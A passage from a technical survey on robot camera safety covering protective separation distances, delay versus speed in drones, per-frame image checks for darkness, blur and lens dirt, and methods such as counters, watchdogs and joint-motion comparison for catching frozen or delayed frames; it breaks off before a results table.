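S_p is the protective separation distance. S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it brakes. C is how far a part of the body can enter the monitored area before the sensor responds. Z_d allows for error in the person's measured position, and Z_r for error in the robot's. Without C and the two Z terms, the sum is the same as in the gripper example.

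*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives an example in which a robot moving at 1.0 meter per second takes 0.2 seconds to react and then decelerates at 2.0 meters per second squared, while a person walks at 1.6 meters per second. C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.33 meters. The required separation distance is 1.90 meters, and each extra 100 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.26 meters.

The survey then gives the example of a workstation with only 1.5 meters available. By the same formula, the robot would have to slow to about 0.72 meters per second. At its original speed, it would have to cut its reaction time from 200 to about 46 milliseconds. Slowing down by a little over a quarter is probably easier than removing three quarters of the delay.

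A robot cell can protect people without relying on the policy's cameras. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a horizontal laser scanner with two zones around the robot. The arm runs at full speed when both zones are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when the person enters the inner one. Covering the camera doesn't affect the scanner. If the scanner covers every way a person could reach the arm, the camera monitor only has to prevent collisions with objects, so it can use the stopping distance d instead of the much larger S_p.

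### Stopping times of real robots

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) takes a stopping time of 0.15 seconds from the datasheet of the UR5, a small industrial arm, and adds a controller reaction time of 0.08 seconds. The arm moves at up to 0.3 meters per second, so its average deceleration while stopping is 2.0 meters per second squared, close to the 2.5 in the gripper example.

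With allowances of 0.12 meters for reach and measurement error, the protective distance is about 0.35 meters. This assumes that the person approaches at no more than 0.8 meters per second because the workspace is small. At the usual 1.6 meters per second, the distance would be about 0.53 meters, and that increase is larger than the distance the robot moves during the stop.

Legged robots are harder to plan for. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid working behind a light curtain, whose stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride. A constant deceleration doesn't describe this well, so the study uses the longest measured stopping time. The robot's speed also adds to the person's when the robot walks toward the curtain.

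According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover the mobility of a robot mounted on a moving platform. The designer of such a robot can use the moving-hazard formula in ISO 13855, but has to measure the braking distance with the same floor surface and load as in service.

### Policy timing and chunk length

Large policies are slow by the standards of robot control. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives a typical rate of 5 to 10 chunks per second, while the controller that carries out the commands runs 100 to 1,000 times per second. Small policies on fast hardware are faster. Seligmann and colleagues report that the vision-language part of X-VLA, a policy with 0.9 billion parameters, takes 17 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. Generating the actions takes additional time.

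If a robot computes its next chunk of commands while carrying out the current one, the current chunk must last at least as long as the computation. The number of commands in it must therefore be at least the computing time multiplied by the number of commands per second. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk, so a robot that runs at 50 commands per second needs at least four commands, which last 0.08 seconds. This is far fewer than the 25 that π0 executed.

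Computing time therefore does not force the long wait between images. If the robot in the gripper example replaced its half-second chunks with chunks of 0.08 seconds and still acted on alarms only between chunks, its stopping distance would fall from 0.375 to 0.165 meters. However, it would change chunks more often, and each change can cause a jump in the motion. Letting the monitor interrupt a chunk reduces the distance to 0.125 meters without shortening the chunks.

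The monitor sometimes has extra time because the policy doesn't always misbehave immediately after a fault. In Suh and colleagues' runs with a frozen wrist camera, the wild movements took more than a second to develop, so an alarm after 150 milliseconds would have come well before them. The margin would be smaller for a blackout. There would be no margin if a person began walking toward the arm just after the last good image, because the person would already be approaching when the alarm came.

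### What drones show about delay and speed

Drone researchers have studied the link between delay and speed most closely. In *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019), Davide Falanga and colleagues worked out how much perception delay a robot can tolerate at a given speed. Their robot doesn't brake for an obstacle. It keeps its forward speed and dodges sideways, which gives a different formula:

v_max = R / (t + 2√(w/a))

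R is the distance at which the sensor detects the obstacle, t is the delay, w is how far the drone must move sideways and a is its sideways acceleration. The drone speeds up over the first half of w and slows down over the second, which takes 2√(w/a) seconds in total.

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, used this formula to compare the three kinds of camera from the 2019 study. They assumed a range of 2 meters, a sideways acceleration of 10 meters per second squared and a dodge of 0.8 meters:

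| Camera | Delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary camera | 26 ms | 3.38 m/s |
| Stereo pair | 17 ms | 3.43 m/s |
| Event camera | 7 ms | 3.49 m/s |

An event camera reports changes in brightness pixel by pixel instead of sending whole frames. Cutting the delay by almost three quarters raises the speed limit by only 3 percent, because the dodge itself takes 0.57 seconds. Doubling the sensor's range would double the limit. But delay still matters for slower systems. With the 0.65-second delay from the gripper example, the same drone would be limited to about 1.6 meters per second.

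Delay also matters more for an agile machine. If the drone could accelerate at 200 meters per second squared, replacing the ordinary camera with the event camera would raise its speed limit by about 14 percent. Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza later built an event-camera system with a total delay of 3.5 milliseconds, and their drone used it to avoid obstacles at relative speeds of up to 10 meters per second.

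Later work has added delays that the original formula leaves out. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) includes the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Mandaokar and Rinner include the time the software needs to decide that an obstacle calls for action. On their radar-equipped drone, processing a frame took about 14 milliseconds, but the median time from first tracking an obstacle to deciding to dodge was 61 milliseconds. In the gripper example, confirmation also takes longer than the earlier steps, at 67 milliseconds compared with 30 for transfer and scoring.

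They also found that the formula's top speed is slightly too high. The formula allows the drone to finish its dodge just as it passes the obstacle, so the gap can be too small shortly before that. To keep the full gap throughout, a drone flying at the formula's top speed for a 2-meter sensing range would have to start reacting more than 2.2 meters away, before the sensor could detect the obstacle.

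A drone with a working sensor can dodge, but a robot that has lost its camera has no reliable way to choose where to go, so the braking formula is the right one for a camera monitor. Before spending money on reducing a delay, designers can still compare it with the time the machine needs to move or stop, as in the drone studies.

### Fast checks and large vision-language models

Some monitors send images to a large vision-language model and ask whether something has gone wrong. The model can recognize problems that a simple image check can't, such as the robot picking up the wrong cup, but it takes much longer. The four-billion-parameter model in Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison needed about 550 milliseconds per query.

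Suppose the gripper's monitor uses that model and starts a new query as soon as the last one ends. In the worst case, the fault begins just after a query has taken its image. The monitor has to finish that query, which shows nothing wrong, and then run another. With 20 milliseconds for the stop command, the delay is 1.12 seconds even without a confirming query. This compares with the faster checks as follows:

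| When the robot can act on an alarm | Total delay | Stopping distance at 0.5 m/s | Stopping distance at 1.5 m/s | Highest speed with 0.30 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three bad frames | 0.15 s | 0.125 m | 0.675 m | 0.91 m/s |
| At the end of a 0.5 s chunk | 0.65 s | 0.375 m | 1.425 m | 0.41 m/s |
| After a 550 ms model query | 1.12 s | 0.61 m | 2.13 m | 0.26 m/s |

A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.79 meters in 1.12 seconds. A monitor this slow can't protect someone who was 1 meter away in the last good image, however slowly the arm moves.

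Some monitors are slow, as vision-language models are, because they make the policy generate many versions of each action chunk and measure how much the versions differ. Seligmann and colleagues compared three detectors that draw 32 samples at each step, and had to test them on recorded rollouts because they were too slow for a running robot. Their own detector adds little computing time but, like any check on features or actions, has to wait for the policy to run.

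A slow monitor is acceptable when the hazard develops slowly, as with grease on a lens or a stalled task, or when the robot can detect the hazard from far enough away. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that helps small aircraft avoid each other. Its cameras can reliably detect an approaching aircraft at 287 or 525 meters, depending on the aircraft's size. That leaves 14.35 or 13.12 seconds, respectively, before a head-on collision, which is enough time for several queries to a large model.

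An arm working beside people or fragile objects has at most a few tenths of a second to react. It needs an image check that runs on every frame and can stop the arm in the middle of an action chunk. A larger model can run alongside it to look for wrong objects and stalled tasks, as long as the robot's speed limit doesn't depend on the larger model's output.

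## Checking single images for darkness, blur and obstruction

The fastest image checks take less than a millisecond per frame, so a monitor can run several of them within the 30 milliseconds allowed for transfer and scoring in the gripper example. They examine each image separately, so they miss frozen frames, which can be detected only by comparing one frame with another.

### Brightness and contrast

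The simplest check counts how many pixels have each brightness level, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). This histogram gives the average brightness and the share of clipped pixels, which are so dark or so bright that they hold no detail:

clipped share = (pixels at 5 or below + pixels at 250 or above) / all pixels

The limits of 5 and 250 are only typical choices. A hand pressed against the lens makes almost every pixel very dark, and direct sun makes many pixels very bright.

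*Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016) describes a histogram rule for a stereo camera on farm machinery. The rule required at least 10 percent of the brightness levels to contain at least one pixel. It detected a fully covered lens but missed a partly covered one, presumably because the clear part of the image still contained enough brightness levels.

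Entropy measures the same spread more finely:

E = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of pixels at level k. E is 0 when all pixels have the same level and 8 when they are spread evenly over 256 levels. In *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms*, Hagui, Mahjoub and Boukhris (2016) looked for sudden drops in entropy on fixed surveillance cameras. They report a detection rate of 71.5 percent. Large objects moving in front of the lens caused false alarms.

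A brightness check can raise a false alarm at night. If a robot carries its own lamp, most of the image can be black while the area around the gripper is sharp and well lit. A covered lens also removes edges from the image, so measuring local contrast helps to tell the two cases apart.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions for Camera Tamper Monitoring* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) combines contrast and brightness measurements for fixed cameras. It measures contrast as the average difference between neighboring pixels, sampled every fourth row and column. The monitor reports a covered lens if contrast falls below 45 percent of its recent normal value and average brightness has changed by 20 to 45 levels. It excludes images that trigger an alarm from the "normal" average, so a hand that stays on the lens doesn't shift that average.

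They compared the combination with simpler checks on artificially altered video, using 80 sequences of each kind. These are the percentages of sequences that set off an alarm:

| Check | Lens covered | No change | Sudden change in lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in average brightness | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Loss of contrast | 96.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Change in histogram | 100 | 15.0 | 100 |
| Combined rule | 93.8 | 3.8 | 10.0 |

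Loss of contrast alone detected a covered camera about as well as the combined rule did. The combined rule scored better overall mostly because it caught more abrupt changes of scene. Its brightness limits exclude very dark images from the cover rule, so a robot that uses it should have a separate check for black frames. The full method took 0.79 milliseconds per 1280 × 720 image on an ordinary processor.

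A robot's wrist camera is harder to check than a fixed camera. The wrist camera's normal contrast changes whenever the arm moves from a cluttered shelf to a bare table, so the average contrast of recent images is a less reliable baseline.

### Blur and the plain white wall

The usual blur check uses the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbors:

L = up + down + left + right − 4 × center

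L is large at sharp edges and small where brightness changes gradually. The monitor calculates L for every pixel and takes the variance, a measure of how widely the values are spread. A low variance suggests a blurred image.

Take a patch six pixels wide in which every row is the same. The up and down neighbors then equal the center, so L becomes left + right − 2 × center. These are the results for the four inner pixels of each row:

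| Patch | Brightness along a row | L | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 60, 60, 60, 150, 150, 150 | 0, 90, −90, 0 | 4,050 |
| The same edge, blurred over three pixels | 60, 60, 90, 120, 150, 150 | 30, 0, 0, −30 | 450 |
| Plain wall | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Mild blur cuts the variance to a ninth. But the wall has the lowest variance of all, even though the camera is working properly. An arm would set off a false alarm whenever it turned its wrist camera toward a bare tabletop.

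Noise causes the opposite error and can make a blurred image pass as sharp. Random noise with a standard deviation of s adds 20s² to the variance, because the squares of the five weights in L add up to 20. A standard deviation of just 3 levels adds 180. Dim light can cause both blur and noise, so a blur check should come with a noise estimate.

### Replacing a blurred image with an older one

*LOVON* (Peng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the Laplacian check on walking robots that search for an object and approach it. Each step shakes the camera. If an image's Laplacian variance is below 150, the software discards it and gives the object detector the last clear image instead.

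In tests at 0.3 to 0.7 meters per second, this raised the share of usable detections by about 15 percent, and smoothing the detector's confidence over time brought the gain to about 25 percent. The filter also helped a four-legged robot find objects it had lost. Search time fell from 46 to 22 seconds for a backpack 4 meters away but barely changed for a person, who was easy to detect anyway.

Replacing blurred images leaves the robot acting on an out-of-date view. The camera delivers about 15 images per second, so at 0.7 meters per second the robot walks nearly 5 centimeters for each image it replaces. After ten blurred images in a row, it is acting on a view from two thirds of a second and 47 centimeters earlier. That may be acceptable when the robot is walking to a chair across the room, but it is much riskier when an arm is about to touch something, given the harm that frozen images did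 in simulation.

If a hand covers the lens, the image has few sharp edges, so the rule counts it as blurred. The rule as Peng and colleagues describe it doesn't limit the age of the last clear image, so the robot could keep receiving that image for as long as the hand stayed there, which is usually more dangerous than receiving a black one.

A robot can keep the benefit by limiting how many images in a row the filter may replace. In the gripper example, the filter could replace images for the 67 milliseconds that the monitor needs to confirm a fault, after which the monitor should raise the alarm.

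### The quality gate in LIBERO-MAX

Appendix H of LIBERO-MAX (September 2026) contains an unusually complete test of image checks on a robot policy. Zhang and colleagues put a quality gate between the cameras and the policy, X-VLA. Whenever X-VLA takes new images, the gate checks both camera views and repairs any poor ones. It needs no training and no clean reference image.

To estimate noise, the gate filters out gradual changes in the green channel and takes the median size of what remains. Edges hardly change the median because they affect relatively few pixels, while noise affects nearly all of them. The gate activates when the estimate is 12 or more on the 0–255 scale. Fine texture such as woven cloth or gravel could also raise the estimate.

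To find obstructions, it looks for dark connected regions:

1. Mark every pixel whose red, green and blue values are all 2 or less.
2. Join marked pixels that touch into regions.
3. Keep a region if it covers at least 0.2 percent of the image, measures at least 8 pixels in both directions and fills at least 85 percent of the rectangle around it.
4. Discard the result if it covers more than 30 percent of the image. Otherwise, activate the gate if it covers at least 3.5 percent.

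The repair fills the blocked areas from their surroundings and then smooths the noise while trying to preserve edges.

Zhang and colleagues ran 300 test cases in which noise and black patches appeared partway through a task. Half had noise with a standard deviation of 24 and 8 percent of the image blocked, and half had 36 and 16 percent. They ran each case with and without the fault, and compared no repair, constant repair of every image, and gated repair. The success rates work out as follows:

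| | Without the added fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Constant repair | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Gated repair | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Gated repair turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, a net gain of 7.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 11.3). The gain was similar at both strengths of the fault. But gated repair had no clear advantage in success rate over constant repair (difference 0.3 points, interval −3.3 to 4.0). Its main benefit was speed on good images, where it averaged 9.1 milliseconds for both views, compared with 14.6 for constant repair. On faulty images, both took about 49 milliseconds.

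The gate detected the test faults reliably. It activated on every new set of images after the fault began and on only 1.43 percent of those in runs without a fault, some of which may already have been degraded. However, the faults were far above the gate's limits. Even the weaker setting blocked 8 percent of the image, more than twice what the gate needs to activate, so the test provides little evidence about faint faults. The rule also looks for almost perfectly black rectangles, but a real hand lets some light through at its edges, and mud is rarely rectangular or pure black.

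A completely black frame would probably pass, because the gate discards dark regions that cover more than 30 percent of the image and a black frame has almost no noise. Discarding such a region makes some sense in a repair tool, since a black frame leaves nothing to repair from. A safety monitor needs to stop the robot when a dark region is this large.

The gate also runs only once every 30 commands, so a monitor meant to stop the arm would have to take the same measurements on every frame. The arm would still need a way to stop even with image repair, because success with repaired images was 19 points lower than without the fault.

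### A fixed landmark in view

If a certain object should always appear in the same place in the camera's view, the monitor can check that it is still there. Ingibergsson and colleagues placed a white square with a black cross in the lower part of their stereo camera's view, and the software had to find more than 900 three-dimensional points in that area. This tested the lens, the focus and all the image processing at once. Like the histogram rule, it missed the partly covered lenses, because a landmark can only be used to check the part of the lens through which the camera sees it.

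Ordinary features of the scene can serve as landmarks too. In *Poster: Camera Tampering Detection for Outdoor IoT Systems*, Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026) stored eight normal pictures of an outdoor scene in different light and weather. Their software finds distinctive corners in a new picture and matches them with the stored ones. If too few match, it checks for blur using the Laplacian and for a blocked lens using the spread of pixel brightness. If enough match, it uses their positions to check whether the camera has been rotated.

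On 1,200 pictures, half of them abnormal, these rules were right 90.5 percent of the time and a small neural network 99.75 percent. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the rules' false alarm rate was about one normal picture in ten, and the network's about one in 600. The rules were also slower, taking 70 milliseconds per picture compared with the network's 20. But they needed only eight pictures, all normal, while the network needed 2,400, half of them abnormal, and would need a new set if someone moved the camera.

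One false alarm in ten is far too many for a robot that checks 30 frames per second. Waiting for more frames may not help much, because if one frame fails the test due to lighting, the next frame, 33 milliseconds later, will probably fail too.

For a robot arm, a mark on the table is a suitable reference for the scene camera, although the arm or a person will sometimes hide it. For a wrist camera, the gripper's fingers could be the reference, since their expected position can be calculated from the joint readings.

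### Quality scores made for human eyes

No-reference quality scores rate an image without a clean copy to compare it with. BRISQUE, a widely used one from 2012, subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. In natural, undistorted photographs, these values follow a fairly regular bell-shaped distribution, which blur and noise change in different ways. BRISQUE describes the distribution with 36 numbers, and a model trained on people's ratings converts these numbers into one score.

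That last step is a problem for robots. According to *Distortion-Resilient Robotic Imitation Learning for Autonomous Cable Routing* (2026), mainstream scores are still designed only to predict how good an image looks to a person. In tests with a real UR5 arm, *Embodied Image Quality Assessment for Robotic Intelligence* (2024) found that compression and darkening affected a picking task more than noise and blocked areas did, which looked bad to people but affected the robot only slightly.

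Even a score made for robots may not carry over from one policy to another. In LIBERO-MAX, π0.5's performance fell far more with noise and blocked areas than with changed lighting. According to the cable-routing study, an earlier quality score for robots rates only one view at a time, although robots usually combine several. A BRISQUE score can help maintenance staff notice that a camera is getting worse, but it is a poor basis for stopping an arm unless the designer has tested it against that arm's failures.

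### Mapping dirt on the lens

Car makers need more detail than a single score because dirt usually covers only part of a lens. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) divided images from four car cameras into tiles of 64 × 64 pixels and trained a network to mark each tile for opaque dirt, which hides what is behind it, and transparent dirt, which blurs or distorts it.

Recall was about 99 percent or better on every camera, but precision ranged from 59 percent at the front to 71 percent on the right, so about four in ten of the front camera's alarms were false. The network often mistook motion blur at high speed for transparent dirt. False alarms waste washer fluid in a car that washes its own lenses and interrupt the work of a robot that stops when it detects dirt.

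*SoildNet* (Das, 2019) describes a much smaller network for car chips, with 87,601 parameters and a 478-kilobyte file. The network identified 93 percent of tiles with opaque dirt, such as mud, but only 60 percent of those with a transparent film, such as grease. It was wrong about 40 percent of the tiles it marked as transparent.

Newer networks label every pixel. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) reached 94.0 percent accuracy with such a network, compared with 87.4 percent for an earlier network that used tiles of 4 × 4 pixels, although the two had different training data. They also found that the public dataset split sequences of near-identical frames between training and testing, which inflates the measured accuracy. Of its 5,000 images, 685 had plainly wrong labels and about 1,375 were labelled inconsistently with other images.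 If people disagree about where transparent dirt begins, some of a network's apparent false alarms are differences in judgement rather than errors.

*DeepBlindness* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) maps haze, defocus and motion blur instead of dirt, at about 130 images per second. Knowing the type of fault helps because motion blur calls for a shorter exposure and defocus for refocusing. After training on synthetic images alone, the network identified the type of blur correctly in 100 percent of its synthetic test images but only 45.5 percent of real photographs. Training that included real photographs raised the latter figure to 93.5 percent. Robot builders should expect a similar drop on real images if they train a detector on synthetic dirt.

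Cars already use this kind of detection, but its reliability is in dispute. In July 2026, as part of an investigation that is still open, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter about the part of its driver-assistance system that should detect when the cameras' view is poor. In the letter, which covers nine crashes, NHTSA asks whether the system fails to detect glare, fog and airborne dust and to warn the driver in time. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction once it comes into view and how long it then takes to alert the driver, which are the same kinds of delay as in the gripper example.

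NHTSA leaves out conditions that the car can correct, such as darkness by using headlights or rain by using wipers. A robot could likewise switch on a lamp before treating a dark room as a fault, as long as it slows down while checking whether the lamp helped.

### Limiting the check to the part of the image that matters

Many false alarms come from applying one limit to the whole image. A wrist camera normally shows part of the gripper, and a held object can block much of the view. A speck of dirt in a top corner may never cover anything the robot needs to see.

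The remedy is to set a separate limit for the region of interest, the part of the image that the task depends on. Suppose a 640 × 480 image has a region of 160 × 120 pixels around the fingertips, and a splash covers 100 × 100 pixels inside it. A check on the whole image would miss the splash, which covers 3.3 percent of the image, just under the LIBERO-MAX limit of 3.5 percent. A check on the region would catch it because it covers 52 percent of that area.

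The designer can record normal runs and mark which pixels the gripper's fingers cover at each opening width. The monitor then leaves out those pixels, and it can allow more obstruction once the gripper has closed on an object. However, it will miss a hand that covers only the excluded pixels.

Dirt outside the region of interest can also be harmful, because a neural network combines information from the whole image. Uřičář and colleagues point out that older vision software, by contrast, often works on one part of an image at a time, so a car can switch it off only where the lens is dirty. Before trusting a region of interest, a designer should paste patches of dirt onto recorded images at many positions and check which positions change the policy's commands.

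Each camera also needs its own thresholds. Ma and colleagues trained a network on one surveillance camera, and it caught 89 percent of tampered frames from that camera with about 5 percent false alarms. On a second camera, it caught no tampered frames at any threshold that kept false alarms to 5 percent. Uřičář and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they trained on a car's front and rear cameras and tested on all four. A robot's wrist and scene cameras differ at least as much, so each needs thresholds chosen statistically from its own normal recordings.

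For an arm, the best starting point is to check brightness and contrast in every frame, within a region of interest set for each camera. These checks run fast enough to stop the arm in time, and they catch the most obvious faults. A Laplacian blur check is worth adding where the view usually contains edges. Dirt maps can be computed less often.

| Check | Fault caught | Cost | Typical false alarm |
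|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness and clipped pixels | Darkness, overexposure, full cover | Under 1 ms | Night scene lit by a lamp |
| Loss of contrast | Covered lens | Under 1 ms | Bare table or large object close to the lens |
| Variance of the Laplacian | Motion blur, defocus | One simple pass over the image | Plain white wall |
| Noise estimate and dark regions | Noise, black patches | 9–10 ms for two images | Woven cloth, black tool |
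| Fixed landmark or matching corners | Full cover, defocus, moved camera | 70 ms with eight stored pictures | Person or arm in front of the landmark |
| BRISQUE | General distortion | Several passes and a small trained model | Odd-looking image that the policy handles well |
| Network that maps dirt or blur | Mud, drops, dust, haze | About 8 ms on a graphics card for haze and blur | Motion blur mistaken for dirt |

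## Catching frozen, delayed and repeated frames

A frozen image passes every check in the previous section if it was sharp and well lit when the camera took it, because its brightness, contrast and Laplacian variance don't change. It is also familiar input for the policy, since it comes from the same normal run. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, the policies' commands hardly changed for the first second after a freeze.

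The only thing wrong with a frozen or delayed frame is its age. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists camera faults for testing self-driving cars, and three of them can't be shown in a single frame. "Silent failure" repeats the last healthy frame, "temporal misalignment" delivers every frame a fixed number of frames late, and "temporal ghosting" blends the current frame with an older one. To catch these faults, a monitor needs either the time the sensor took the image or something to compare the image with.

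In the gripper example, the newest image the monitor has scored is normally between 30 and 63 milliseconds old. A steady delay adds a fixed amount to that age, while a freeze makes it grow by one second every second.

### Timestamps, frame counters and checksums

The most direct way to find an image's age is to subtract its timestamp from the current time. The timestamp has to come from the sensor, because if the computer stamps images on arrival, an old image that the camera driver sends again will look new. The camera's clock also has to match the robot's, because an offset of 50 milliseconds makes every image seem 50 milliseconds older or newer than it is.

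A frame counter works without matching clocks. The sensor numbers its frames, and the receiver compares each number with the previous one. AUTOSAR, a partnership that writes software standards for cars, sets out the possible results in its *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024):

- If the number is unchanged, the data is a repeat or nothing new has arrived.
- If it has gone up by one, nothing is missing.
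- If it has gone up by more than one but stays within a set limit, the loss is acceptable.
- If it has gone up by more than the limit, the receiver reports an error.

A steady delay passes this test once it has begun, because late frames still arrive in order.

AUTOSAR combines the counter with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short number that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver recalculates. The CRC also covers the counter, so a damaged counter is unlikely to pass as a fresh one. A CRC can't detect a freeze by itself, because an old image still matches its old CRC.

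Some cameras can add error-checking data to the images they send. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group, publishes the Camera Service Extensions (CSE), which add to a widely used connection between image sensors and processors. According to the alliance's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams*, the first version has a 32-bit checksum (CRC), a frame counter for detecting lost or duplicated frames, and a message counter that can reveal a stopped or stuck transmission. The alliance designed CSE for cars but also recommends it for robotics.

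Version 2.0, from April 2024, adds authentication and optional encryption, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*. These features matter if someone might replay old video on purpose, because anyone can calculate a valid CRC for a forged frame, but creating a valid authentication tag requires a secret key. Only alliance members can get the specification. A builder using ordinary USB cameras has to rely on whatever frame numbers and timestamps the driver provides.

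The monitor should check the counter as close to the policy as possible. A check at the camera port would miss a freeze that begins later in the software, such as when a blur filter keeps substituting the last clear image. AUTOSAR warns that loss and delay may go unnoticed if the receiver doesn't run its check at regular intervals.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer restarts whenever a new frame arrives and raises an alarm if it runs out. It detects when a camera has stopped sending frames, but not when a driver keeps sending the same image, because each copy restarts the timer.

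Hugging Face's *Cameras*, a manual page for the open-source robot software LeRobot, describes a function that returns the newest frame the program hasn't used yet. If there is none, the function waits up to 200 milliseconds by default and then reports an error.

An unused frame can still be old, though. Suppose a program calls this function once per half-second chunk, and the camera delivers its last frame just after a call. The next call returns that frame immediately, although it is nearly half a second old. The call after that waits for a new frame, so the error comes about 1.2 seconds after the last one. A gripper moving at 0.5 meters per second would have traveled 0.6 meters by then.

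Running the watchdog separately from the policy, on every frame, is safer. In the gripper example, a frame is ready 30 milliseconds after the camera takes it. With a 100-millisecond timer and 20 milliseconds for the stop command, braking starts 150 milliseconds after the camera takes the last good image, the same delay as for a covered lens.

The OpenVINO software toolkit's *Cameras* recommends that real-time control use a call that returns the newest frame without waiting. If the camera has stopped, that frame may be the same one as last time, so the program also needs to check the frame's age.

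### Why comparing images is ambiguous

A stuck sensor can send an old image with a new frame number and timestamp. To detect this, the monitor has to check the image itself, most simply by comparing it with the previous one.

Camera systems that replace a car's mirrors have to detect a frozen picture and promptly alert the driver. Texas Instruments (2023) describes doing this by calculating a CRC signature for each displayed frame and comparing the signatures. One of the company's display controllers counts successive frames with the same signature, resets the count when a signature differs, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a limit that the designer sets.

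Whether this works for a robot depends on image noise. If random noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, two pictures of a motionless scene differ by about 2.3 levels per pixel on average. Copies of a frozen frame are identical, so an exact match would be strong evidence of a freeze.

Noise reduction and compression can remove the small differences that noise normally creates between successive images, and a simulator without added noise has none. A working camera on a still robot in a still room can then produce identical images. A check can tolerate small differences to catch frozen frames that the software has compressed again, but this makes a frozen camera even harder to distinguish from a working one viewing a still scene. Comparing successive images also can't detect a steady delay or a replayed clip, since the picture keeps changing in both cases.

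### Comparing image motion with joint motion

Proprioception settles the question whenever the robot moves, because the picture should then change by a predictable amount. For a wrist camera that moves sideways, the expected shift between frames is:

shift in pixels = f · v · Δt / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, v the camera's speed, Δt the time between frames and Z the distance to the scene. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a speed of 0.5 meters per second, 30 frames per second and a table 0.5 meters away, the picture should shift by 20 pixels per frame, so a shift of zero is easy to notice.

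At 5 millimeters per second, the shift is only 0.2 pixels per frame, which noise could hide. The monitor can instead wait until the expected shift reaches, say, 2 pixels, and compare the new image with the older one from the start of that interval. The arm travels about 1.7 millimeters in that time at any speed, so the monitor takes longer to detect a freeze when the arm is slow, but the arm doesn't move any farther in the meantime.

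Most of a scene camera's picture is supposed to stay still, so the monitor has to use the joint angles to calculate where the gripper should appear and check for motion only there.

This method can raise false alarms when a working wrist camera faces a plain wall or an object in the gripper fills its view, because the image doesn't shift as the arm moves. The check provides no information when the arm is still, so the robot should wait for a frame with a new number before it starts moving. The joint readings also need an age check, because if a computer fault froze both the images and the readings, they would still agree.

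| Fault | Checks that can catch it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera stops sending | Watchdog, image age | Brightness and blur checks on the last image |
| Driver resends an old frame with its old number and timestamp | Counter, image age, image comparison, joint motion | Watchdog |
| Sensor puts a new number and timestamp on an old picture | Image comparison, joint motion | Watchdog, counter, image age |
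| Steady delay | Image age, joint motion with an estimate of the lag | Watchdog, counter, image comparison |
| Old clip replayed with new numbers and timestamps | Joint motion | Watchdog, counter, image age, image comparison |

Joint motion appears in four of the five rows, but it only helps when the arm is moving. Counters and timers are still useful because they take little compute and also work when the arm is still.

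A learned monitor can also predict how the picture should change as the arm moves. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses recent images, joint readings and the current action chunk to predict what each part of the scene camera's view should look like. It raises an alarm when something the robot's motion doesn't explain stays in the arm's path.

This method was designed to detect obstacles, though, and would probably be poor at detecting a frozen picture. To prevent false alarms, it ignores differences between the camera picture and the prediction where the arm itself should appear, and counts only those along the arm's upcoming path. A frozen picture differs from the prediction mostly where the arm is now and where it used to be.

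### ActFovea's consistency score

ActFovea, the monitor from Yu and colleagues, combines most of these checks without retraining the policy. It uses joint angles and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in each camera's view and where it should move next. It then finds the gripper in the actual image and scores how well the two agree:

- **Position:** how far the gripper in the image is from its predicted place.
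- **Movement:** whether it moves in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount.
- **Freshness:** whether the timestamp is healthy, expected motion is missing, or the image resembles an earlier one.
- **Actions:** whether the joint readings match the commands.

A weighted average of these and similar scores gives the overall consistency for each camera. Scores with little evidence behind them move toward 0.5, and healthier cameras count for more. The risk r is 1 minus the combined consistency, and the final score is:

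R = β · r̄ + (1 − β) · r + penalties

where r̄ is a running average of r and β sets how much the past counts. The penalties are for missing camera data, estimated lag and calibration errors, and R can't go below 0 or above 1.

ActFovea starts a hold immediately when there is strong evidence of a replayed image, or after a run of stale frames when the evidence is weaker. During a hold, the arm gets no movement commands and the gripper keeps its last command. The hold ends after enough fresh evidence. If the image stays stale, ActFovea stops permanently, in some cases after one small backward movement.

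Yu and colleagues tested this with π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 for each method and condition. In the delay test, both cameras ran three frames behind the joint readings. In the freeze test, both cameras repeated one frame until the episode ended. The results are percentages of episodes:

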